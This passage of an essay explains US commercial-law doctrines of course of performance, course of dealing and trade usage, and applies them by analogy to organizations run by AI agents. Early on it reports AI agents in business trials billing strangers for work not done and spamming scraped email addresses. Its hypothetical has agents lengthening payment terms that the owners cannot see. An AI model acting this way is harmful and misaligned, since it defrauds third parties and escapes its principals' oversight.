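# Course of performance and course of dealing as baselines built from an organization's own past conduct

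## Gaps in instructions and the practices used to fill them

Course of performance and course of dealing are commercial law doctrines under which a court works out what an agreement requires by looking at how the parties have behaved. Course of performance concerns their conduct under the agreement in dispute, and course of dealing concerns their conduct in earlier transactions with each other. A related doctrine, usage of trade, concerns what firms in the same line of business regularly do. In the United States, all three are part of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales and other commercial transactions that state legislatures enact as law.

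Courts apply these doctrines to parties who trade with each other and look after their own interests. An organization run by AI agents (software that plans and acts with little step-by-step direction) differs because it acts for its owners. But its instructions also have gaps, and it also builds up a record of how it acted when it reached them. Nobody wrote the commercial doctrines with such an organization in mind, so they apply only by analogy to whether it can be judged against that record.

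### Why agreements have gaps

No contract covers everything. A buyer and a seller of steel can agree on quantity, price and delivery date without discussing how much surface rust is acceptable or who bears the cost if a bridge on the route closes. They cannot foresee some events, they think others are too unlikely to be worth paying a lawyer to address, and they leave out some points because both consider them obvious.

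In *Custom in the Courts*, a study of how US courts handle trade usage, Bernstein (2015) weighs "specification costs", the expense of spelling terms out, against "interpretive error costs", the losses that follow when a court misreads the deal. A longer contract costs more to write but leaves fewer terms for a court to supply and possibly get wrong.

A gap-filler supplies a missing term and may be a rule of law or a source of evidence about what the parties understood. A default rule is a legal gap-filler that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, Section 2-310 of the Code makes payment due when the buyer receives the goods. If a contract sets no time for some other action, the Code generally allows a reasonable time, and Bernstein notes that trade usage helps determine how long that is.

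In a 1999 article that Bernstein quotes, the law professor Clayton Gillette gives the usual economic account of how default rules should be set. Merchants cannot specify every contingency, so the defaults that keep contracting costs lowest are the ones most merchants would have chosen had they negotiated the point. If nine pairs of merchants in ten would settle on payment within 30 days, a 30-day default spares those nine pairs from writing a clause, and the tenth pair writes its own. Gillette adds that trade usages can supply such majority defaults.

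The official comments to former section 1-205 of the Code, as published by the Hawaii State Legislature, distinguish mandatory rules from default rules, which parties can change by agreement. The Statute of Frauds, which requires written evidence of certain sales contracts, is mandatory, so neither a private agreement nor a trade practice can set it aside. Many of the Code's other rules on sales are defaults that apply "unless otherwise agreed".

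The comments then say that the agreement that displaces a default rule includes both the contract's words and the practices that both sides took for granted. The use of past conduct as a standard depends on this point. The default rule applies only where the parties have no such agreement, so a court deciding when a buyer must pay looks at the contract's words and the relevant practice before it falls back on payment at receipt.

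Practice also differs from a default rule of Gillette's kind, which is based on an estimate of what most parties would have wanted. Evidence of how a particular buyer and seller behaved is meant to show what those two understood, and they may have been unusual.

### Why Llewellyn turned to practice

Bernstein attributes the Code's reliance on practice to Karl Llewellyn, its principal drafter. Llewellyn was a leading legal realist. The realists were American jurists who thought law is best understood from what courts and people actually do. Applied to sales, the idea is that merchants write for other merchants in shorthand, and an outsider who reads it literally will misunderstand the bargain.

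The official comments therefore direct courts to interpret a commercial agreement by the parties' language and actions, read in light of commercial practice and the surrounding circumstances. They reject the "lay-dictionary" reading, which gives each word its everyday meaning, and the "conveyancer's" reading, which treats the document as complete and exact, as a lawyer who drafts transfers of land would. Commercial practice can affect the meaning of even a number. In Bernstein's example, 490 tons may satisfy a clause for "500 tons" in a trade where loads routinely run a little over or under.

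Llewellyn doubted that an ordinary trial could do a good job of establishing what the practice was. A 1941 draft gave the task to "Merchant Experts on Mercantile Facts". Without them, he wrote, even a dispute over whether textiles met the required standard could take three weeks to prepare, and the seller's chosen witness tended to be the seller's "man". The adopted Code omitted the expert panels, and Bernstein doubts that courts reliably identify usages without them.

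### From contracts to mandates

An organization takes its instructions from its principals, the people or body on whose behalf it acts and who may direct it, such as a company's owners or a legislature. Their express instructions are its mandate. Mandates have gaps for the same reasons contracts do, and also because principals delegate in order not to decide everything themselves. This makes a gap in a mandate harder to interpret than a gap in a contract. The principals may have overlooked the point or thought it obvious, but they may also have meant the organization to use its own judgment.

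An agent given a bare instruction has to fill in the gaps. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a startup's account of its own experiment, describes giving seven AI models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to "make as much money as possible". Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Nearly all the models chose to stay idle for most of the period, one for over 40 hours without a break. None of the seven earned any revenue. The directive did not mention invoices or bulk email, but few owners would accept that this omission authorized false billing.

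Principals can respond by writing more instructions. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, set some limits in advance for a similar trial that began on November 30, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents could not make unsolicited offers to strangers, had to make refunds easy and had to deliver within 24 hours. Each rule closes a gap that somebody has already noticed. For the remaining gaps, the organization's own earlier decisions are an obvious place to look.

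A precedent here is a recorded earlier decision that an organization treats as guidance for later ones. AI agents already produce something close to this. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two agents that kept passing the same website update back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access to carry it out. After this incident, the network of agents running the business changed its own rules, and a coordinating agent now steps in when others disagree.

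A baseline is the standard against which someone compares an organization's present conduct. An auditor might use the organization's mandate, industry practice, or what the organization did last year. Drift is the gradual movement of conduct away from what the principals directed or would have accepted. An organization can therefore act exactly as it did last year and still be some distance from what its principals wanted.

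### How far AI agents run businesses in late 2026

AI agents now run real businesses, though these are small, mostly lose money and have people close by. In one well-documented case, Andon Labs handed Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a payment card and internet access. Luna's only instruction was to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices, hours and staff. Andon Labs remains the workers' legal employer. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one clerk described the job as almost like running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000.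 Newer models have not yet done better in short trials. In the November test, three leading models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports 12 sales across the 15 businesses and a loss at every one, from $18 to $503. Agents have done better with existing businesses. The startup Skyfall AI bought three small digital businesses for its agents to run. One has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another is slightly below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to assess. Those figures come from the company, and Stanciuc notes that a human owner still approves the most important decisions.

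Luna's shop also shows how an organization's practice can imply different requirements from its written policy. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training but took no contractual action. Stan reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

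### The wholesaler

Suppose AI agents run a wholesaler on behalf of its owners, the principals. The owners' mandate requires the wholesaler to sell "on ordinary commercial terms" but does not specify how long customers may take to pay.

During the first year, customers get 30 days to pay, so a shop that receives goods on March 1 must pay by March 31. After that, the period lengthens by 1% a month, compounding. The first increase is about seven hours, and after *n* months of lengthening the period is 30 × 1.01ⁿ days.

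| Time since the wholesaler opened | Days customers have to pay |
|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 30.0 |
| End of year 2 | 33.8 |
| End of year 3 | 38.1 |
| End of year 4 | 42.9 |
| End of year 5 | 48.4 |
| End of year 6 | 54.5 |

The payment period passes 60 days, twice its original length, in the tenth month of the seventh year. Throughout, the owners see sales totals but not payment terms, so a $10,000 sale looks the same to them whether the customer has 30 days to pay or 54.

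Can the wholesaler's record show what its owners wanted when they asked for "ordinary commercial terms"? And if the lengthening was an early drift from their wishes, can it become the standard for judging the wholesaler's later conduct?

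## Course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade

Suppose one of the wholesaler's customers, a shop, signs a one-year supply agreement that calls for "prompt payment". The shop pays each monthly bill on the thirtieth day, and the wholesaler accepts each payment without comment. In the eighth month, the wholesaler insists that "prompt" means within ten days. Commercial law has rules for such disputes.

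The rules are in section 1-303 of the Code, and the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) gives the text in force in New York. According to the official comments in the South Carolina Legislature's version, section 1-303 combines older provisions that treated course of performance separately from the other two doctrines. New York has also kept section 2-208, the older section on course of performance in sales, which has nearly the same wording (New York State Senate, *Course of Performance or Practical Construction*).

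### Course of performance

Under section 1-303(a), the parties' "sequence of conduct" in a transaction is a course of performance if it meets four conditions:

- The agreement involves repeated occasions for performance by a party.
- The other party knows the nature of that performance.
- The other party has an opportunity to object to it.
- The other party accepts the performance, or acquiesces in it without objection.

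The shop's payments meet all four requirements. The monthly bills gave the shop repeated occasions to perform, the wholesaler's accounts show when each payment arrived, and the wholesaler could have complained but did not. A court could treat the seven payments as evidence that both sides understood "prompt" to mean within 30 days.

If any condition is missing, there is no course of performance. A one-off sale of a delivery van involves no repeated occasions for performance. If the shop paid into an account that showed only monthly totals, the wholesaler would not know when the money had arrived. A wholesaler that protested every month could hardly have acquiesced.

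The official comments to section 2-208, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes, justify the doctrine on the ground that the parties "know best what they have meant by their words". Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, quotes a court that gave the greatest weight to the interpretation the parties had adopted before any dispute arose. Before a dispute, neither side has much reason to behave in a way that would help it in court.

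A single occasion does not establish a course of performance. A comment to section 2-208 excludes "a single occasion of conduct", and although the current comments to section 1-303 omit that sentence, the definition still requires a "sequence". If the shop pays on the forty-fifth day once, after a flood, the wholesaler may stay silent out of sympathy or oversight, so the silence is poor evidence of what "prompt" meant when they signed. Neither the section nor its comments specify how many occasions above one are enough.

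The wholesaler's record fits these conditions less well when the other party is its owners. Their mandate gives it repeated occasions to set payment terms, but they see only sales totals. They do not know what terms it has been giving, so their silence is not acquiescence in those terms.

### Course of dealing

Now suppose the shop has no annual agreement and buys each month's stock under a separate contract. If it paid for each of the first twelve orders on the thirtieth day, those payments may form a course of dealing for the thirteenth order, because they were made under earlier contracts. The same payments would count as course of performance if they had been made under the contract in dispute.

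For a course of dealing, section 1-303(b) requires a sequence of conduct in previous transactions between the same parties that is "fairly to be regarded as establishing a common basis of understanding". Farnsworth explains that those transactions must be similar to the present one. A single transaction is again not enough. He cites a Montana case in which a bank had held and paid one check, and the court ruled that this was not a sequence.

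The definition has no separate conditions about knowledge or the chance to object. Farnsworth notes that a party could not help being aware of its own dealings. The record must still point to a shared understanding. If the wholesaler had marked each of the twelve invoices "extension granted this once", the shop would have a long record of paying after 30 days but little basis for saying both sides regarded 30 days as normal.

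### Usage of trade

Usage of trade depends on what other people do. Section 1-303(c) defines it as a practice with "such regularity of observance in a place, vocation, or trade" that a party may justifiably expect it in the present transaction. A firm can therefore be subject to a usage it has never followed.

A usage of trade does not have to be universal. Older English law required a custom to be "ancient or immemorial", but no such test applies under the comments that the South Carolina Legislature publishes. A usage can be new, and it can be one that "the great majority of decent dealers" follow even if some others cut corners. Courts can still reject a dishonest or unconscionable practice that has become standard.

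A usage of trade applies to parties who work in the trade and to others who know or should know of it, so it can apply to newcomers who are unaware of it. Farnsworth cites a case in which a trade association's meaning of "first quality" bound a buyer that was not a member and did not know that meaning. He also cites an English case from 1832 about a usage under which a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200.

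The party relying on a usage must prove its existence and scope as facts, commonly through expert witnesses, although Bernstein questions how well courts handle such proof. If the usage is in a written trade code, the judge interprets the code as a matter of law. The party must also give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise.

Sometimes the evidence shows a clear practice but no single figure. Suppose every wholesaler in a trade gives shops credit, but the period varies from 30 to 60 days. The Code's default rule is payment on receipt. Under the official comments, a shop that relies on the usage is entitled to at least the smallest departure from that default that it can show, which here is 30 days' credit.

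| | Whose conduct counts | When it takes place | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of performance | The parties' own | Under the agreement in dispute | Repeated occasions, knowledge, a chance to object, and acceptance or acquiescence |
| Course of dealing | The parties' own | In earlier transactions | A common basis of understanding |
| Usage of trade | Other people's, in the same place or trade | By the time the parties make the agreement | Enough regularity to justify an expectation |

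### The order of priority

Under section 1-303(d), all three practices help establish what an agreement means. They can also supplement its terms, by adding something the parties did not write down, or qualify them, by narrowing something the parties wrote. A court can consider these practices without first finding the written words ambiguous. According to the official comment to section 2-202, which the D.C. Council publishes, past dealings and trade usages are part of the meaning of a written contract's words unless the parties have "carefully negated" them.

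When the sources seem to conflict, the court's first task is to read them as consistent with each other wherever that is reasonable. Only if no such reading is reasonable does section 1-303(e) rank them:

1. Express terms prevail over all three kinds of practice.
2. Course of performance prevails over course of dealing and usage of trade.
3. Course of dealing prevails over usage of trade.

Express terms rank first, followed by the other evidence in order of how close it is to the present agreement. Suppose wholesalers in the trade usually give 60 days to pay, the shop's earlier contracts with this wholesaler allowed 45, and both sides have treated 30 as the limit under the current agreement. If the three cannot be reconciled, the limit is 30 days. If the current agreement also includes the term "payment within 20 days of invoice", the limit is 20 days.

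Under the exception in Section 1-303(f), a course of performance that contradicts a written term may still be evidence that a party has waived the term or that both parties have modified it.

### The Restatement and the UN sales convention

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, but it is not a statute. It covers all kinds of contracts, including those outside the Code. Section 222 deals with usage of trade and section 223 with course of dealing, and Farnsworth describes their rules as analogous to the Code's.

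The Restatement's rule on course of performance differs more from the Code's. Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, part of a free online textbook, reproduces it. The conditions in section 202(4) are close to the Code's, but a course of performance that meets them gets "great weight" in interpretation, whereas under the Code it is "relevant". The comment excludes conduct on a single occasion or by one party only. One-sided conduct may be evidence against the party that engaged in it, but "self-serving conduct is not entitled to weight". An organization's record of decisions that its principals took no part in looks much more like one party's conduct than like a shared practice.

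Even conduct that meets every condition may turn out to be a mistake. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, several railroads agree to share the costs of another railroad on a "wheelage basis". For several years they pay in proportion to the stock they own in it. Then all but one of them agree that this was a mistake and that they should pay according to how much they use its property. Stock ownership has so little to do with any possible meaning of "wheelage" that the years of payments do not support reading the term that way. By contrast, in another illustration a company has agreed to pay royalties on sales of an antiseptic made from a secret formula. After the formula appears in medical journals, the company pays for 25 more years, then argues that its duty ended when the secret did. Those payments are strong evidence that the duty continued.

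The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), which governs many sales between businesses in different member countries, including the United States, departs further from the Code. CISG-online reproduces article 9 in *Art. 9 CISG*. Article 9(1) binds parties to usages they have agreed to and to "any practices which they have established between themselves". Unless they agree otherwise, article 9(2) also binds them to usages that they knew or ought to have known and that traders of the relevant kind widely know and regularly observe in international trade.

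Under Article 8(3), courts determining intent must consider all the relevant circumstances, including "any subsequent conduct of the parties", according to the digest by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The article does not require that the conduct be repeated or that the other side fail to object to it. Conduct that would fail the Code's test for course of performance can therefore still be evidence of intent under the treaty.

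The treaty is stricter about usages that the parties never discussed. Trans-Lex, a database of transnational commercial law, explains that the requirement that a usage be observed in international trade excludes domestic or local usages. Parties can still adopt a local usage by agreement, and UNCITRAL reports a decision holding that an agreed usage need not be widely known.

The treaty also does not rank practice above usage. Johnson (2012) argues in *The Hierarchy That Wasn't There* that American courts have wrongly read the Code's ranking into it. Johnson's main example is a dispute between Treibacher, an Austrian seller of a hard metal powder, and TDY, an American buyer. Their contracts provided for delivery "to consignment". TDY offered evidence that in its trade a buyer on consignment owes nothing for material it has not withdrawn. Treibacher relied on the parties' own conduct to show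 that TDY had committed to buying the full quantity.

The trial court weighed all the evidence and found for Treibacher. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed, but it stated that the parties' course of dealing controls over a conflicting trade usage. Johnson considers the trial court's finding sensible but objects to the Eleventh Circuit's automatic rule. He reads the treaty as requiring a court to ask which meaning the particular parties intended, which in some cases will be the trade's meaning.

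### Nanakuli v. Shell

*Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), a dispute over asphalt in Hawaii, involved most of the Code's rules at once. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the older sections, 1-205 and 2-208. Nanakuli was the smaller of two major paving contractors on Oahu. From 1963 to 1974 it bought all its asphalt from Shell under two long-term contracts. The second, signed in 1969, set the price as "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery".

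The largest paving jobs came from government agencies, which did not accept clauses passing on increases in the cost of materials. If Nanakuli bid for a job based on asphalt at $44 a ton and the price then rose to $76, it lost $32 on every ton the job required. Suppliers on Oahu dealt with this through price protection. They gave advance notice of increases and charged the old price for a time, or on the tonnage a paver had already committed to its customers.

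Shell did the same at first. In 1970 it announced an increase from $35 to $40 a ton, effective September 1. After Nanakuli protested, Shell held the old price for four months, during which Nanakuli bought 3,300 tons. Shell then raised its price to $44 on January 1, 1971, but Nanakuli paid $40 a ton for the 1,100 tons it bought over the next three months.

In November 1970 Shell wrote to its customers in Hawaii that it would no longer guarantee prices for the length of a construction project. It asked them to sign a supply contract within 15 days of winning a job. Nanakuli did not sign one, because it believed its long-term contract already covered the point. The Ninth Circuit later reasoned that if the 1969 agreement included price protection, Shell could not end that protection by letter.

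By 1974 Shell had reorganized its asphalt business, and the managers who negotiated the 1969 contract had gone. In a letter dated December 31, 1973, which reached Nanakuli on January 4, Shell raised the price from $44 to $76, effective January 1. Nanakuli asked Shell to hold the old price on 7,200 tons. The new managers had not seen the contracts before they met Nanakuli about the request. They searched files that went back only to 1972 and did not ask Shell's representative in Hawaii, who knew about the earlier price protection. Shell refused the request. One manager said that agreeing would set a bad precedent, since price protection was not Shell's "current policy".

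A jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, nearly all of the $230,400 it lost from the $32-per-ton increase on 7,200 tons. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but the Ninth Circuit reinstated it. The appeals court held that reasonable jurors could have found that price protection was part of the contract, but it did not decide that question itself.

### Why two occasions were enough

Shell argued that its conduct in 1970 and 1971 was not a course of performance. It cited one comment excluding a single occasion of conduct and another stating a preference for treating ambiguous conduct as a waiver. On that view, Shell had twice chosen to give up its right to the posted price, without accepting that the contract required it to.

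The Ninth Circuit answered that Shell had raised its price only twice under the contract before 1974 and had protected Nanakuli both times. On this reasoning, a court should look at the share of occasions as well as the number, because two out of two is stronger evidence of a practice than two out of 20.

A 1970 internal Shell memo also helped Nanakuli. In it, a manager who had negotiated the contract wrote that if Nanakuli could not be persuaded to pay the new price from September, Shell's representative might "bargain" over how long to keep the old one. The court took this as a sign that Shell thought it owed Nanakuli some protection. The preference for waiver applies only where conduct is ambiguous, and the jury could find that Shell's was not. Shell also protected Nanakuli from price increases in 1977 and 1978. It did so under different contracts, so this was not performance of the 1969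 agreement, but the court thought it could have reinforced the jury's view.

The Code's test is whether the other party accepted the conduct, but Nanakuli was obviously happy to pay less, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what the contract meant. Shell's conduct is more persuasive, because Shell twice gave up money and one of its managers wrote as though the company had to. Conduct against a party's interest is better evidence of an obligation than conduct that benefits it. By the same reasoning, a record of agents giving themselves more freedom would be weak evidence that their principals had agreed to it.

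### How practice qualified a written price

The contract set the price at "posted price at time of delivery", and express terms prevail. Shell argued that this settled the matter. It also argued that the relevant trade was the sale of asphalt, which would have left out the practices of firms selling aggregate, the crushed rock that pavers mix with asphalt.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's broader definition of the trade as asphaltic paving in Hawaii. Oahu was a small market with two asphalt suppliers, and Shell's representative visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly. Managers from two aggregate companies testified that their firms had given pavers price protection since at least the early 1960s. Chevron, the other asphalt supplier, had protected Nanakuli's larger competitor on 12,000 tons in March 1969, just before Nanakuli signed with Shell. Chevron's written contract with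 that competitor did not mention price protection either. Shell could not identify any supplier that had refused protection before Shell itself did in 1974.

To reconcile price protection with the written price, the court relied on the duty to read practice and express terms as consistent wherever reasonable. It held that a usage may qualify a term but not totally negate it, and gave the example of a usage that let the buyer set the price as a total negation. Price protection applied only when prices rose, and only to work Nanakuli had already committed to at the old price. The posted price governed everything else. The jury could therefore treat protection as an exception to the written term, and the rule that express terms prevail did not apply.

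The court drew on earlier cases that had narrowed apparently clear terms in similar ways. In one, a clothing contract allowed delivery in "June-Aug.", and the seller made its first shipments around August 15. That court let the buyer offer evidence that in the teenage clothing trade the phrase meant large shipments in June and July, with only about a fifth of the goods left for August. In another, the dispute was over a 6% shortfall from the minimum cooling capacity specified for an air-conditioning system, and the court allowed evidence that the trade accepted reasonable variations.

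### What is left of the written term

Written terms will seldom prevail if only a total negation counts as a conflict. A clause that sets the price as of the time of delivery puts the risk of an increase on the buyer. Price protection moves much of that risk to the seller when the clause matters most. Treating price protection as an exception leaves the clause in force but removes much of what Shell could expect to gain from it.

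The Ninth Circuit quoted a leading treatise by James White and Robert Summers, who wrote that the priority of express terms "really cannot be taken at face value". The court conceded that this reading was "at odds with the actual wording of the Code" but thought it described some of the cases realistically.

Other courts have given written terms more protection. A New York court refused to hear evidence that oil companies customarily renewed service station franchises unless the operator had broken the contract, because the agreement let either side end it on 90 days' notice. A federal appeals court, by contrast, allowed a fertilizer company to argue that a minimum of 31,000 tons a year was only a projection, to be adjusted to the market. Farnsworth observes that both courts tested whether the evidence was consistent with the written terms, but did not apply the test in the same way.

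A good argument for the more flexible approach is that people in a trade may routinely make an exception that their printed forms do not mention, and a court that enforces only the form gives them a bargain neither side expected. The danger is that one party will invent or exaggerate a practice after the fact to rewrite the contract, so the Ninth Circuit required a usage to be definite and widespread enough to prevent this. Judge Anthony Kennedy, concurring in the result, stressed that Nanakuli's case rested on well-established custom that the parties knew or should have known about when they made the contract.

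Without that custom, Nanakuli might well have lost. In a 1971 case from another federal appeals court, a manufacturer had accepted returns of some goods that were not defective under its written warranty. The distributor argued that this practice should count, but the court held that the written terms controlled. The Ninth Circuit suggested that evidence of a trade usage might have changed that result. *Nanakuli* therefore supports reading a written term in light of a whole market's practice much more strongly than it supports letting two parties' conduct alone narrow that term. It offers even less support to an organization that can point only to its own record.

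## When a tolerated departure changes the terms

Suppose the shop's agreement with the wholesaler requires "payment within 20 days of invoice" instead of "prompt payment". The shop still pays its first seven bills on the thirtieth day, and the wholesaler doesn't complain. Then the wholesaler demands payment within 20 days. Because express terms prevail over practice, the shop will find it hard to argue that "20" meant 30. It can still argue that the wholesaler gave up the 20-day limit, or that the two parties changed it.

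### Three readings of the same leniency

The shop's lawyer could use the seven payments to interpret the contract, as evidence of what the parties meant from the start. Perhaps both used "invoice" to mean the monthly statement, which the wholesaler sends ten days after each bill. If so, payment on the thirtieth day after the bill was on time, and the wholesaler never had a right to earlier payment.

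If the lawyer argues waiver, the position is that the payments were late but the wholesaler chose not to enforce the 20-day limit. That limit remains in the agreement, and the wholesaler can usually enforce it again in later months if it gives notice.

If the parties modified the contract, they replaced 20 days with 30. Benoliel explains in *The Course of Performance Doctrine in Commercial Contracts* (2019) that a modification binds both parties as firmly as the original contract did, and that neither can withdraw it alone. The wholesaler would therefore need the shop's consent to return to 20 days.

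| Reading | The seven payments | The remaining months | Who can impose a 20-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | On time | 30 days | Both parties, by a new agreement |
| Waiver | Late but excused | 30 days until the wholesaler gives notice, then 20 | The wholesaler alone, unless the shop has relied on the longer period |
| Modification | On time once the change took effect | 30 days | Both parties, by a new agreement |

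The shop's conduct and the wholesaler's silence are the same in every row. Similarly, when owners knowingly tolerate a departure from their mandate, an outsider sees only that they did not object. The outsider can't tell from that whether the owners were showing what they had meant all along, excusing some lapses, or adopting a new rule.

### Waiver and modification under the Code

The exception for waiver and modification in section 1-303(f) is subject to section 2-209, which the New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* sets out in five subsections.

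Under subsection (1), an agreement to modify a sales contract needs no consideration, the thing of value that each side must normally give to make a promise binding. The wholesaler can therefore agree to 30 days and get nothing in return. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* for section 2-209 add a requirement of good faith. If a supplier extorts a higher price without a legitimate commercial reason, the modification is invalid. A shift in the market that turns the contract into a loss may be a legitimate reason, even if it would not excuse the supplier from performing.

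Under subsection (2), the parties can agree that only a signed writing will change their contract, and since June 2026 New York's version has also mentioned other signed records. If a merchant puts such a clause on its own form, a customer who is not a merchant must sign it separately. Under subsection (3), the Statute of Frauds also applies to the contract as modified. According to the comments, a party trying to prove a change for the future needs at least an authenticated memo if the price is $500 or more. Seven months of silence produce no memo, so the shop may fail to prove a modification.

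The shop can then fall back on subsection (4), under which an attempted modification that lacks the required writing "can operate as a waiver". The shop still benefits from the wholesaler's leniency, but without the permanence that a modification would provide.

Subsection (5) lets the wholesaler withdraw a waiver for the "executory" part of the contract, the part nobody has performed yet. The shop must receive reasonable notice that the wholesaler will require strict performance. An email in July stating that bills from August onward are due in 20 days would probably be enough. The seven earlier payments stay excused.

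A party cannot withdraw a waiver if doing so would be unjust because the other party has materially changed its position in reliance on it. Suppose the shop, counting on 30 days' credit, promised a restaurant the same terms until the end of the year. If the wholesaler returns to 20 days, the shop must pay for goods ten days before the restaurant pays for them. A court could hold the wholesaler to 30 days for those goods. Other people are likely to make more arrangements that depend on a departure the longer a party tolerates it.

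When a wholesaler's agents have lengthened payment terms, the owners who want to shorten them are more like a party withdrawing a waiver than one that has agreed to a modification. They never bargained with the agents for the longer period, so they don't need the agents' consent to shorten it. The comparison to waiver is imperfect, because waiver assumes that the owners knew what they were giving up. But customers who have already bought on 54-day terms may have relied on them. The owners can order a return to 30 days for new sales, but they may still have to honor the longer period on existing ones.

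### The preference for waiver, and clauses against it

A court often cannot tell whether an act shows what a term meant or excuses a breach of it. In such cases, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* for section 2-208 favor waiver whenever that reading, together with the right to withdraw the waiver, is needed to "preserve the flexible character of commercial contracts" and prevent surprise or hardship. A supplier can then do a customer a favor in a bad month without changing the contract. The preference did not help Shell in *Nanakuli* because the jury could find Shell's conduct clear.

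Many firms try to settle in advance whether tolerating a departure changes the contract. A no-waiver clause provides that a party does not give up a right by failing to enforce it. A no-oral-modification clause provides that only a written document can change the contract. Benoliel examined 1,550 commercial contracts that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found a no-oral-modification clause in 80.06% of them. Those contracts were also more likely than the others to contain a no-waiver clause, which suggests that the drafters had not simply pasted in the no-oral-modification clause.

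A no-waiver clause gives the shop a standing warning that the wholesaler's silence is not consent. This makes it harder for the shop to claim surprise or reasonable reliance on the extra ten days. But a party can also waive the clause. According to Ben-Shahar's *Rights Eroding by Past Breach* (1999), American courts find implied waivers despite a no-oral-modification clause if the other side relied on the course of performance. If the wholesaler ignores both the 20-day limit and its no-waiver clause every month, a court may conclude that it has given up both. The comments to section 2-209 support this, because they explain subsection (4) as a way to stop signed-writing clauses from taking away the other legal effects of the parties' actual conduct.

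Such a clause therefore works best with an occasional reminder. A one-line note accepting the third late payment but reserving the right to enforce the 20-day limit would protect the wholesaler better than the clause alone.

Benoliel's count bears on a wider dispute over whether parties want their conduct to change their contracts. Supporters of the doctrine argue that intentions change with circumstances, so repeated conduct is better evidence of what the parties now want than a document they signed years ago. Opponents reply that most firms say in writing that they don't want their conduct to have this effect. The 80% figure is good evidence of what large companies want when they sign, but it is weaker evidence against the supporters, who argue that firms later change their minds.

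### The English objection

English courts do not use the parties' later conduct to interpret a wholly written contract. The classic authority is *James Miller & Partners Ltd. v. Whitworth Street Estates (Manchester) Ltd* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. An English company and Scottish contractors had used an English standard form for work in Scotland, and they disagreed about which country's law governed the contract. Lord Reid refused to consider what they did after signing, reasoning that otherwise a contract could mean one thing when signed and something else a month or a year later. The House of Lords confirmed the rule in *Schuler v Wickman* (1973). That contract made weekly visits to six car manufacturers a "condition", and the judges would not use the parties' later conduct to decide whether a single missed visit allowed Schuler to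 end it.

Lord Neuberger, then president of the UK Supreme Court, defended the exclusion mainly on grounds of cost in a speech to banking lawyers, *The impact of pre– and post-contractual conduct on contractual interpretation* (2014). Later conduct is rarely clear, so each side would offer its own explanation and the court would have to hear witnesses on both. If parties knew their conduct counted, they would also keep "scurrying back to their lawyers" to check that an act would not harm their position. He accepted that the evidence would sometimes help but thought those few cases did not justify the expense in all the others.

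Neuberger added that a mass of such evidence would draw attention away from the words the parties chose. It could also be unfair to outsiders, such as a bank that takes over the wholesaler's right to payment, reads "20 days" in the contract and has no way of knowing about seven months of silence. He also doubted that judges are good at commercial common sense. A judge who knows how a deal turned out may end up deciding what the parties should have agreed.

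The English exclusion has limits. Neuberger explained that a court may consider later acts if the contract is partly oral, since witnesses will have to testify anyway about what the parties agreed. It may also consider them in a claim for rectification, in which a party asks the court to correct a document that fails to record what both sides intended.

Lord Reid's warning has less force once a court separates interpretation from modification. If the wholesaler and the shop agree in month four to change 20 days to 30, it is not strange that their contract requires something different a year later. The warning applies only when a court presents a change as the original meaning.

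Even then, later conduct may be evidence of an intention that has not changed. McLauchlan (1999) makes this kind of argument from New Zealand in *A Contract Contradiction*. He agrees that parties should not be able to say with hindsight what they meant, but argues that reliable evidence of what they did or told each other, before or after signing, may show how they understood the words at the time. He thinks the Commonwealth rule contradicts the law on whether a contract exists at all, where courts do consider actual intentions. In an 1864 case, a contract for cotton "ex Peerless" failed to identify which of two ships of that name the parties meant. McLauchlan argues that if evidence had shown that both parties had the same ship in mind, there would plainly have been a contract despite the ambiguity.

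In American law, the Code's comments describe the parties' action under an agreement as the "best indication" of its meaning, which is a stronger claim than McLauchlan needs. The claim is easier to accept when the conduct began early, before either side had a reason to want a change. If the shop paid on day 30 from the first bill onward, its payments may well reflect what the parties understood when they signed. But if it paid on day 20 for four months and then slipped to day 30, the later payments look like a departure that the wholesaler tolerated. The wholesaler's agents gave 30 days for the first year and longer only after that, so the longer periods are poor evidence of what "ordinary commercial terms" meant at the outset.

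### The Canadian middle course

Canadian courts admit evidence of later conduct only where a contract is ambiguous. The leading case, *Shewchuk v. Blackmont Capital Inc.* (2016), concerned Shewchuk, a stockbroker in Blackmont's Calgary office. According to Law360 Canada's *Contracts* (2017), his pay plan gave him 52% of the fees that Blackmont earned from a retail transaction. It also covered referrals to the firm's Capital Markets group in Toronto, for which the fees were discretionary. According to the case summary that Deloitte reproduces, the trial judge thought the background to the contract suggested an agreement with the retail group, and dismissed Shewchuk's claim for breach.

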